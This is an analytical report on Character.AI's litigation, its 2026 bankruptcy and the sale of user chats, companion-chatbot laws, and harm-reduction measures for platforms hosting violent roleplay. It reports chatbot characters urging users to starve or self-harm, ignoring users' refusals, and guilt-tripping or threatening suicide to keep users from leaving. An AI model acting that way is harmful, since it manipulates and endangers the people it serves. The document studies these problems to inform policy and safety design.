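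On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in central Florida let most of the case go ahead but dismissed a claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress. She accepted that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech, but was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the model's output was speech. In her view, the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count as speech. She also treated the app as a product for Garcia's claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in the chats. The company did not rely on Section 230 in its motion, so she had no need to rule on it.

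The ruling was preliminary, so Conway had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true. Other courts don't have to follow it, and it concerned a child. Under the same reasoning, an adult who only disliked the slap in the greeting would be complaining about an idea in a story and would probably lose. An adult whose refusals the app ignored could blame the app's design, but she would still have to prove an injury that the law recognises, and being upset for an evening is unlikely to be enough.

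No jury heard the case. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Google and Character.AI agreed in principle in January 2026 to settle several lawsuits. Wisner Baum, a law firm that represents claimants, lists five, filed in Florida, Colorado, New York and Texas, and notes that the terms are confidential. OpenClassActions' *Character.AI & Google Settle Teen Chatbot Harm Lawsuits* reports that *Garcia* and the four related suits provide no fund from which other users can claim. MLex's *Character Tech, Google settle Colorado suits over AI chatbots, parties tell court* (2026) reports that by the end of July the parties had signed agreements in the Colorado cases and were waiting for judges to approve a settlement involving a minor.

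The settlements may have been good for the families, but they leave the law unclear and most of the evidence private. One parent who had sued told the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) that the company was fighting to keep the family's case out of public view. The parent asked Congress to create clear liability for AI products, like the liability for unsafe consumer goods.

### Kentucky's complaint

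A state can sue without waiting for an injured user to come forward. On 8 January 2026 Kentucky sued Character.AI, becoming the first state to bring a case over harm by chatbots, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). The suit relies largely on consumer-protection law, which bars companies from treating customers unfairly or misleading them about safety.

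In October 2026 the state made public some previously secret passages of its complaint. Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, describes several conversations from 2025. In one, a character insulted a user who was worried about their weight and told them to starve. In another, a character encouraged a user who was thinking of self-harm. The complaint doesn't make the circumstances clear or give the users' ages, though it alleges that some were children.

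The missing circumstances matter because a villain might say something equally vile in a story the user was enjoying. One example is stronger than the others because the user plainly didn't want what the character said. In March 2025 this user emailed the company's help centre to complain that a character had mocked them as mentally ill and told them to throw themselves off a bridge. If the email is genuine, someone had also told the company about the problem, which makes it harder to argue that the company couldn't have foreseen later incidents.

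The allegations remain unproven. Oberoi, a journalist, tried to reproduce the behaviour in October 2026 and couldn't, but this was a single test and the platform had added safeguards in the meantime, so it is little evidence about what happened in 2025.

### What the bankruptcy means for claimants

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed legal, regulatory and operational difficulties and warned that it would close the platform if it found no suitable buyer. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating under court supervision while it reorganises or sells what it owns.

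The bankruptcy filing automatically paused most private lawsuits against the company. It did not pause claims against Google or the founders in the same way, and it generally doesn't stop a state from enforcing its laws. Kentucky can therefore continue its case, but it would have to go through the bankruptcy process to collect any money.

People with injury claims against Character.ai may find little money left. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* names two winning bidders. Disney would pay $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and for certain legal claims the company owns, and Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC would take over the platform. The second bid is worth over $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026).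 Secured lenders and the costs of the bankruptcy case are generally paid first. People with injury claims then share what remains with other unsecured creditors, unless insurance or another defendant pays.

They also can't simply pursue the new owner. The court notice reproduced in *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) describes a sale "free and clear" of claims, so the buyers would get the assets while the lawsuits stayed with the old company. *Disney Wants Character.AI's Tech Without Its Lawsuits* (Park, 2026) relays a Wired report that Disney asked Character.AI to file for bankruptcy for this reason. The platform's buyer wanted similar protection. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that its contract, signed on 16 November for $10 million, required a court finding that it was not liable for "any user interactions" before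 the sale. The price later rose at auction, and the terms may have changed too.

A failing company can be sold free of old claims because few people would buy it if they also became liable for everything it had done, and without a buyer the creditors might get even less. But the same app, models and characters could then continue under an owner with no liability for past harm. If a character ignores a user's refusal after the sale, that user can sue the new owner, while a user who suffered the same thing a month earlier can claim only against the old company or another defendant.

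### Who gets the chats

The sale includes users' chats, which contain confessions, sexual fantasies and scenes of captivity that many users have told nobody else about. The company denies that it is selling data to a data buyer. It says in its announcement that user information will move with the platform so that people keep their accounts, characters and chat histories. Accounts and data belonging to users under 18 will not transfer, but the chats of minors who got past the age checks could.

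In a notice of 14 October, state attorneys general reserved the right to oppose a sale of Character.AI and listed child safety, age checks and privacy among the issues to resolve, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Thirty-nine states and the District of Columbia then set nine conditions for any buyer. Rijo's *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (2026) reports that none of these conditions appeared in the standard contract the company filed on 5 November.

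American bankruptcy law gives personal data extra protection mainly when a sale would break the company's privacy policy. In that case, the court must appoint an independent privacy ombudsman before approving the sale. Character.AI says its policy allows the transfer. The states and the US Trustee, the Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcies, wanted an ombudsman anyway. On 30 October the judge encouraged the company to consider one but didn't require it, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026).

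The signed contract of 16 November contained promises from Character.AI about users' consent, age checks and dealings with regulators. But Rijo found that these promises end when the sale closes, that the buyer made no privacy or safety commitments for the period after it, and that the chats were to move without further consent. The company's later announcement describes the buyer as committed to high standards of safety and privacy. That statement is much harder to enforce than a term in a court order, so the order matters most for users.

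The court scheduled its hearing on both sales for 7 and 8 December 2026, and the company expects to complete them around the end of the month. Until then, users can still export their chats or delete their accounts. Deleting an account keeps a stranger from gaining control of what happens to it, but people who have stopped using the app may not know they have anything to delete.

### Which laws reach abusive roleplay

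Most laws on companion chatbots deal with children, self-harm or people who mistake a chatbot for a human. They rarely address an adult's story about a violent partner.

| Law | In force since | Main requirements | Does it reach violent roleplay by adults? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | January 2026 | Disclosure that the chatbot is AI, measures against suicide and self-harm content, extra protection for known minors | Only where suicide or self-harm comes up |
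| New York, AI companion law | November 2025 | Regular reminders that the chatbot isn't human, a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts | Only where suicide or self-harm comes up |
| Australia, age-restricted material codes | March 2026 | Measures to keep sexual, violent and self-harm material from children | Mainly through age checks |
| United Kingdom, Online Safety Act | 2025 for the main duties | Action against illegal content, protection of children | Not if the story is legal |
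| China, measures on humanlike AI | July 2026 | Limits on harmful content, manipulation and dependence | Yes |

SB 243 matters most for Character.AI, which is based in California. An operator must tell users that they are talking to AI if a reasonable person could be misled. It must also have a procedure to prevent the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm. If it knows that a user is a minor, it must take steps against sexually explicit images and remind the user every three hours to take a break. An injured user can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

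None of this would have stopped the partner who hits the user at the door. But SB 243 might apply to the companion who threatened to kill himself when a woman tried to leave him, because the law covers what the chatbot says about suicide as well as what the user says. If he had not made that threat, the same possessive character could have pressured an adult to stay without violating the law.

Other states are extending the rules, mostly for minors. A 2026 Washington law, due to take effect in January 2027, restricts manipulative ways of keeping minors engaged. No federal law specifically requires companies to test chatbots for harm to children, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026). The group, which campaigns for AI regulation, wants Congress to impose a duty of care covering foreseeable harm to minors. Adults would still have to rely on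 general law, including consumer-protection rules against unfair or deceptive practices, which suit a complaint about a blurred photo behind a payment screen better than one about a cruel plot.

Britain's Online Safety Act excludes text-only material from its rules on pornography, so a written sex scene doesn't trigger the same age checks as a video. The Act covers platforms where people share the chatbots they make, but a private chatbot with no sharing or search could fall outside it. In February 2026 the government said it would make all chatbots subject to the duties on illegal content. This would partly close these gaps without restricting legal fiction for adults.

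China's draft measures, published in December 2025, go much further. They prohibited content that promotes obscenity or violence, as well as verbal abuse and emotional manipulation that damage the user's dignity or mental health. They also required companion services to stop promptly, without obstruction, when a user asked to leave by button or keyword. The exit rule directly targets abusive treatment and would apply to the last blow in the example. The ban on promoting violence is far broader, and a cautious company might respond by removing the violent partner, even for adults who want to play the story.

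The European Union regulates manipulation more narrowly. Since February 2025, its AI Act has prohibited manipulative techniques that seriously distort people's choices and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The ban might cover a companion that threatens suicide to prevent a break-up, but it almost certainly wouldn't cover a jealous husband in a story the user chose.

### Prosecutions over roleplay text

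Nobody in the United States, Britain or Australia seems to have been prosecuted for writing or hosting text-only chatbot roleplay about adults. American obscenity law can apply to text, but a story about a violent partner isn't obscene just because it is violent.

In September 2025, a Shanghai court convicted two developers of Alien Chat, a companion app, of producing obscene material for profit. It sentenced one to four years in prison and the other to 18 months. The case concerned users' sexual conversations with characters and instructions the developers had written to get the model to produce such material. The developers appealed, and a higher court heard the case in January 2026.

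The developers' instructions made it easier to hold them responsible for the model's words. A company that merely failed to prevent the same conversations would have a better defence. Chinese courts have also jailed people for publishing erotic fiction online, so someone who creates an explicit character in China may be at risk as well as the company.

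## Harm-reduction measures for platforms and their costs

The law lets companies decide how to handle most roleplay about abused adults on their platforms. They can ban a character such as a partner who slaps the user, or allow him and leave users to protect themselves. Harm reduction is a middle course that accepts an activity will continue and tries to make it less damaging. The term comes from drug policy, where health workers gave clean needles to people who were going to inject anyway, to slow the spread of HIV. A character platform would keep the violent partner, but it would tell users about the violence before they opened the chat and make him stop when they told him to.

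No study has shown that playing out abuse harms adults, whereas sharing needles is known to spread disease. Harm reduction for roleplay therefore has to start with problems that users report, such as unwanted sexual scenes and characters who ignore a refusal. A company can work on these without deciding whether stories about violent husbands are bad for people.

### Do bans just move people elsewhere?

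The case for harm reduction over a ban goes roughly like this:

1. People will go on wanting these stories whatever one platform does.
2. If the platform bans them, so many users will move to less careful services that the ban does more harm than good.
3. The platform can reduce some of the harm without ending the activity.
4. So it should do that instead of banning the stories.

Demand does seem likely to persist, given how well similar plots sell in novels. Whether a ban backfires is harder to say, because it depends on how many users move and how much worse the other services are. Let *m* be the share of users who move, and *r* the harm per user on the new service divided by the harm per user on the old one. If everyone else gives up the activity, the ban reduces total harm only when

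m × r < 1

If the rivals are twice as harmful, the ban increases total harm once more than half of the users move to them. If they are only 25% more harmful, more than 80% would have to move. This calculation leaves out any enjoyment or comfort that people lose when they quit, and nobody has measured *m* or *r* for any platform. The argument is also stronger against one company's ban than against a law, which would leave users fewer alternatives.

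### Replika's removal of erotic roleplay

The best-documented sudden ban on erotic roleplay is Replika's. On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. Replika removed erotic roleplay for users everywhere. Its chief executive, Eugenia Kuyda, said the decision had nothing to do with Italy (Tong, 2023, *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?*). When subscribers who had paid about $70 a year for a romantic partner made advances, the chatbot now replied, "Let's do something we're both comfortable with."

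*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) analysed 12,793 posts from Replika communities on Reddit in January and February 2023. After the change, negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141, while positive ones rose from 24 to 60. Posts that mentioned refunds rose from 3 to 321, and posts with terms suggesting mental health problems rose from 4 to 63. There was no similar swing towards negative posts in the same weeks of 2022 or after a later Replika update. The researchers also read 100 posts that seemed to be about serious mental health problems. Only 34 explicitly mentioned such problems, but in 32 of those the user blamed the changes to Replika.

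This is good evidence that an abrupt removal upsets some users badly, but it doesn't show where they went. A refund request suggests that someone wants to leave, but they might not move to another app. Users also had little time to switch. Tong's *AI chatbot company Replika restores erotic roleplay for some users* reported that on 24 March, seven weeks after the removal, Replika brought the feature back for everyone who had joined before February.

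The argument doesn't consider that a user might start roleplaying with another person instead, as at least one did. Travis Butterworth, a leatherworker who thought of himself as married to his Replika, went to online forums to find out what had happened to her. There he met a woman mourning her own chatbot, and they began to roleplay by text, he as a bear and she as a wolf.

The removal probably had a benefit too, since complaints about sexual harassment in Replika's app reviews fell after the company restricted sexual features. A company could try to get that benefit with less disruption to users by giving notice and letting them keep what they had. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, young people who had lost access to companion chatbots similarly wanted time to adjust and alternatives to turn to. One recommended sensible limits and a block on sexual material rather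 than complete removal.

### Filters and the people who leave over them

Character.AI has kept its filters for years, so users have had longer to leave. In the Reddit posts that Kieserman and colleagues analysed, users complained that the filter could cut replies off halfway, sometimes at the climax of a story, yet characters still made degrading remarks about gender or ability. The filter also seemed to change without warning. In Chang, Huh-Yoo and Razi's *Technically Love* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about AI romance, one user had managed a sex scene with a character, but a month later the filter blocked a kiss on the neck.

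Some of these people leave for less restrictive services. Carolina News & Reporter, a student news outlet, found users who had turned to JanitorAI because they thought Character.AI's filter was too strict. Chang and colleagues found that several frustrated users left a platform without giving up AI romance altogether. But 91% of the people in their data posted only once, so the researchers couldn't track individuals from one app to the next.

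The most direct evidence comes from developers whose platforms receive these users. Minh Luong, who built OpenCharacter, recalled in The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026) that users came from Character.AI communities "almost immediately". He gained the first 10,000 by commenting on Reddit and paying a few TikTok influencers. His platform let people bring models with the safety training removed. Another developer, whose core users were aged roughly 16 to 25, was openly trying to profit from Character.AI's ban on minors. A third ran an app that promised private, encrypted conversations, although he could read them all.

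These developers' accounts show that people came, but not what share of Character.AI's users they represent. The accounts also mix two causes, because some users left over the filters and others because of the age ban. Not everyone who leaves a platform ends up somewhere worse. *Large Language Lovers* (2026) reports that people who felt OpenAI was inconsiderate of them moved their companions from ChatGPT to Claude, Gemini, Grok, Le Chat or a model on their own computer. Claude and Gemini are mainstream services that take some care over safety. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) reports that some teenagers stopped using Character.AI partly because they found it too censored, so the filters may have helped them by putting them off.

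Deepfake pornography offers a rough comparison. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) found that posts in the AI sections of two websites rose after the US Congress passed a bill against such images in April 2025, though one of the sites showed no significant change in posts tagged as fakes. Roleplay platforms might respond to pressure differently, because deepfake posts harm real people and the sites that host them have already chosen to ignore objections.

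Displacement is therefore real, but we can't tell from the evidence whether a ban on violent characters would move a tenth of their users elsewhere or nine tenths. The evidence is a reason for companies to avoid suddenly banning things that many adults want, but it doesn't show that bans never work.

### What the NDSS test measured

Wei and colleagues presented a comparison of 16 character platforms at NDSS 2026, a computer security conference. On average, the platforms gave unsafe answers 65% of the time, with rates ranging from just under 39% at LoveScape to about 80% at Joyland. Every ordinary language model they tested stayed below 25%. Character.AI had the third-lowest rate among the platforms. JanitorAI, SpicyChat, Chub AI and CrushOn.AI all had higher rates, so a user who leaves Character.AI for one of them moves to a less safe service by this measure.

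The measure has little to do with roleplay, however. Each question began a new chat and asked for something like a plan for a crime. A judging model then rated the answer from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted 3 or more as unsafe. A villain who gives usable advice on fraud rightly fails this test. But separate questions can't show whether, in a long story that an adult has chosen, a character slowly became more violent than the user wanted, or whether the character stopped when the user asked after 200 messages. Wei and colleagues write that a world of only inoffensive characters "would lack depth", and they don't want platforms to remove every unsafe one either.

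They also tried to predict which characters would do badly. Personality, occupation and relationship to the user were all useful clues, while the place where the scene was set hardly mattered. Popular characters were less safe than others on 13 of the 16 platforms, and on eight of these the difference was statistically significant. The best model for spotting the least safe characters had an F1 score of 0.81:

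F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of flagged characters that are unsafe, and recall is the share of unsafe characters that the model flags. If the two were equal, about one in five flags would be wrong, and the model would miss about one in five unsafe characters. The task would be harder in real use because the researchers left out characters that were only somewhat less safe than average.

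### Reviewing, labelling and ranking characters

**Review of descriptions.** A platform can check what creators write before it publishes a character. Platforms already use keyword filters for this, but they work badly. A language model that reads the whole description should do better, though it would still check only the premise. Having people review every character is impractical. At one minute each, reviewing Character.AI's 18 million characters would take 300,000 hours, or about 150 years of full-time work. But Lee and Joseph found that about 48,000 characters drew more than 80% of interactions, and a reviewer could read those in 800 hours. Checking the rest would depend on software and on someone acting on users' reports.

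Review can be unfair to creators whose work looks more harmful than it is. A hurried reviewer could easily see the word "mafia" in a description and reject a mafia husband who is never violent towards the user. Creators therefore need a reason for each rejection and a way to appeal.

**Tags and warnings.** Archive of Our Own asks authors to pick from a short list of major warnings, including graphic violence and rape, or to state that they chose not to use warnings. Readers can exclude works with these warnings or any other tag when they search. Kieserman and colleagues suggest a similar system for Character.AI but doubt that warnings alone would be enough.

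Research on warnings supports that doubt. *A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings, Content Warnings, and Content Notes* (Bridgland, Jones and Bellet, 2024) combined the results of earlier experiments and found that warnings made people more anxious beforehand but no less upset by the material. Warnings didn't reliably lead people to avoid the material, and sometimes made them more eager to see it.

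These results count against putting a warning screen in front of every dark character, but they count less against tags, which let people filter out content before they see it. A survivor who excludes partner violence from her searches never sees the greeting in which a character slaps her. To find out whether tags work, a platform should count how often people run into scenes they had tried to avoid, rather than measure how they feel after reading a warning.

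Tags need to be specific to be useful. A notice that everything a character says is fiction applies equally to a kindly grandmother and a captor. AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game narrated by a model, describes its content levels with examples. One of the milder levels covers arguments between partners without manipulation or abuse, with the film *Mean Girls* as an example. Automatic tagging would make many mistakes, though. Wei and colleagues' best models scored about 0.7 when predicting which characters would produce toxic or manipulative answers, and 0.59 for adult content. Tagging their own characters would take creators a minute or two and spoil some of the surprise in their stories.

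**Hiding and opting in.** Most of the platforms that Wei and colleagues examined let people hide adult characters, but an adult label doesn't distinguish an affectionate lover from a violent one. A more specific setting could hide partner violence until an adult opts in. It would fail when the chat doesn't match the label. Characters that were not supposed to produce adult content still gave unsafe answers to 46% of the questions about it. Users who want the violent partner would have to click to opt in, and the company would have a record of their taste. That record may pass to a new owner if the company sells the platform, and The Bureau of Investigative Journalism reports that an undisclosed buyer has already acquired OpenCharacter.

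**Limits on ranking.** A platform can also keep characters who play a violent partner off its home page but leave them in search results. This seems the least restrictive measure on the list, because anyone who wants these characters can still find them. Its effect is uncertain, since nobody outside the companies knows how much traffic comes from rankings, and fans also find characters through YouTube and Reddit. Creators would lose some of their audience. Companies might lose some revenue if these characters keep people chatting, which gives them a reason not to adopt the measure.

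### Measures inside the conversation

**Pacing.** *Technically Love* includes a post by a user who had made a character that would no longer let them leave his house. The user wondered whether listing "possessive" among the character's traits was the cause, and whether he could be "healthily possessive" instead. A platform could offer something close to this by having software compare the intensity of each draft reply with what the user has written or asked for. If a draft has the character lock the door when the user has only mentioned going to the shop, the model would write another reply.

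No published trial seems to have tested pacing on a character platform. Chu and colleagues found that chatbots' messages become more extreme as users' messages do, which gives some reason to think pacing would help but also points to a weakness. If each reply may match the last message and go slightly further, the story can still become brutal in twenty small steps, so the software also has to compare replies with the start of the scene. Pacing would also make villains duller. Many users like being surprised, and some already complain that characters have become passive. Letting each user choose how far a character may go unprompted would avoid imposing one pace on everybody.

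**A stop command and check-ins.** A platform can offer a stop button instead of a stop word, since no character in the story can press it. The button should also work without relying on the model. Kaushik Roy, a chatbot researcher, told Carolina News & Reporter that a model follows a guideline with high probability, which leaves a chance that it won't. Ghate and colleagues' tests showed the same weakness. Ordinary software can end the scene every time and then offer to rewrite it, start another or close the chat.

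The button barely inconveniences users who don't need it, but a frightened or absorbed person may not press it. Check-ins are meant to reach that person by pausing the story to ask whether they want to continue. However, interrupting an interrogation scene is annoying, and people soon learn to click through a question they see every ten minutes. It would make more sense to ask at a sharp turn in the story, such as the first act of violence. The question should also come from the platform rather than the character, because "Are you sure you want to leave?" would sound like pressure to stay if a jealous husband asked it.

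**Detecting real distress.** Platforms can use software to look for signs that the user, and not only their character, is in trouble. OpenAI reported in 2025 that around 0.15% of ChatGPT users showed signs of possible suicidal planning in a given week, as described in *Inside Character.AI and OpenAI's Policy Changes to Protect Younger and Vulnerable Users*. If a character platform had the same rate, and its detector caught 90% of these users and wrongly flagged 1% of the others, only about one flag in eight would be correct. Dark roleplay would make even that accuracy hard to reach, because people write that they want to die when playing a character who does.

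The response should therefore be mild in case the alarm is false. A short question outside the story, with an optional crisis line, does little harm to a novelist, but locking the account would punish many people for writing sad scenes. Detection also requires scanning every message, and if a person reviews the flags, the user loses the privacy that may have drawn them to a chatbot. One couple who run a small roleplay app told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism that they read the flagged chats themselves.

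**Limits on session length.** Sam Geisler, a lawyer interviewed by the Bureau, thinks nobody should be able to have a 24-hour chat. A limit that high would affect very few people, but a stricter one would affect many more users on some platforms than on others. Luong said that the average OpenCharacter user spent about 30 minutes a day on the platform and the top 1% spent three to four hours, so a three-hour limit would affect about one user in a hundred. At Character.AI, where the average is around two hours, a two-hour limit would cut off many users, including some who are happily writing a long story.

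There is no good evidence on whether such limits help adults who use chatbots compulsively, and those users can open another app. A limit that people set for themselves and can't lift until the next day would at least help those who already want to cut down. Message caps that users can pay to remove are different. One of the Bureau's developers allows ten free messages a day and said the aim was to restrict free use as much as possible.

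### Auditing the replies

None of these measures can rely on the description alone, because the model writes most of the story. Kieserman and colleagues conclude that platforms will probably have to audit what chatbots say. Auditors can use test accounts to play the same scenes with many characters and record what happens. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) does something similar for vulnerable conversations. It sorts conversations into five states and replies into seven types, then compares how platforms respond to older and younger users. For Character.AI, the age comparison rests on groups of 15 and 17, which are too small to reveal any but large differences.

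An audit of abusive roleplay could measure how often a character continues after the user has clearly refused. If auditors refuse 300 times and the character stops every time, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1%, by the usual statistical rule of dividing three by the number of tests. At that rate, characters on a large platform would still ignore many users' refusals. Companies can also tune a model to pass a known test, so auditors need to vary the scenes and repeat the audit when the model changes.

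Audits that use test accounts place little burden on legitimate users, but invented users may not behave like real ones. Auditing real chats would be more informative, but also much more intrusive unless people volunteer them.

### What companies' written rules allow

Companies disagree about violent and non-consensual fiction for adults. Character.AI prohibits content involving real-world violence, harassment and illegal activity, according to ConductAtlas' 2026 summary, *Character.AI Community Guidelines*. Its filters are also meant to block explicit sex. Fictional violence is less restricted, as the popularity of the partner who slaps the user shows. JanitorAI's *Content Guidelines* cover abuse, torture and non-consensual themes in a policy on violence, and have separate policies for characters who seem to be minors and for family relationships.

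A 2024 version of AI Dungeon's *Community Guidelines* prohibits users from publishing anything with themes of sexual violence, or mature content involving anyone under 18, "fictional or otherwise". Being stricter about publishing is sensible because a published scenario reaches strangers who never asked for it.

Companies that make general-purpose AI write rules for their models as well as their users. In 2025, OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which sets out how its models should behave, ruled out erotica, non-consensual sex and extreme gore except where the context made them appropriate, as creative writing might. It ruled out sexual content involving minors in every context. OpenAI has since revised the document. xAI was more permissive, and in late 2025 its published safety instructions for Grok placed no restrictions on dark or violent themes in fictional sexual content about adults. In summer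 2025, xAI had also written an anime companion called Ani, a possessive lover whose instructions described her as extremely jealous.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers its own customers and people who use other companies' products built on Claude. A character platform that runs on Claude must therefore follow Anthropic's rules, which in 2025 barred erotic chats. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy* records that a restructured version of the policy took effect on 12 November 2026.

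On the same day, Anthropic began prohibiting "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models. *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (Business Standard, 2026) reports that the ban applies only in extreme cases and exempts ordinary frustration, research and dark creative themes. The measures above protect the user, whereas this rule is meant to protect the model, although Anthropic is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status. The exemption should cover someone who plays a cruel captor in a story, but it may not cover someone who spends hours degrading Claude itself with no story. It is harder to judge a user who adds a sentence of plot to make the same abuse look like fiction.

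Written rules are also weak evidence of how characters behave in a chat. A platform can prohibit non-consensual sex and still have characters that ignore users' refusals. An adult user is probably safer on a platform that allows it in stories but ends any scene on request.

### Three characters, three outcomes

Suppose an adults-only platform receives three new characters. One is a possessive lover who hates it when the user sees friends. Another is a husband who hits the user in the greeting. The third is a 15-year-old classmate whose description sets up a romance with the user.

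| Measure | Possessive lover | Violent husband | Child-coded romance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review | Approve | Approve if the platform allows the theme | Reject |
| Tag | Jealousy, control | Partner violence towards the user | No tag would make it acceptable |
| Visibility | Normal search and ranking | Opt-in search, no promotion | None |
| Pacing | He doesn't lock the door unless the user wants that story | He doesn't go beyond the greeting unless the user does | Not applicable |
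| Stop command | Ends the scene, with no plea to stay | Ends the scene, including the violence | Not applicable |
| Audit | Does he object when the real user logs off? | Does he continue after a refusal? | Has the character reappeared? |

The possessive lover needs the lightest restrictions, because his jealousy is harmless as long as it stays in the story. Platforms should worry about how he responds when the user mentions a real friend or needs to go to bed. If he sulks and the app then sends a notification that he misses her, his jealousy is putting pressure on a real person. A rule against guilt-tripping users when they log off would take almost nothing away from the fiction, whereas a ban on jealous characters would spoil it for everyone.

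The violent husband character needs more safeguards, since a user who opens the chat unprepared would see violence in the first message. The tag and the opt-in setting address that, and the stop command lets a user who wanted the scene end it if she changes her mind. Some adults will still find the scene upsetting, and a few may be worse off for playing it. A company could reasonably decide not to host the character, but it should count both the users who would give him up and those who might look for him on a service with no stop command.

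The platform should remove the classmate character, even if the other measures work well. Those measures protect a user who has chosen a story, but the objection to this character doesn't depend on whether the user is willing or can leave. The platform also shouldn't keep the character just because someone may well find a similar one elsewhere, since there is no safer version of an adult's romance with a 15-year-old for it to offer.

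The safety score from the NDSS test would not have caught this character. Characters described as children gave unsafe answers about ten percentage points less often than their platform's average, and teenagers were close to average. A system that flagged only cruel, criminal or hostile characters would send the two adult men to a reviewer but miss a sweet-natured 15-year-old. The platform therefore needs a separate check that considers age and romance together. This check will sometimes remove an innocent school story, which a human reviewer should be able to restore. Changing the stated age to 18 shouldn't be enough to restore the romance if the rest of the description still portrays a child.
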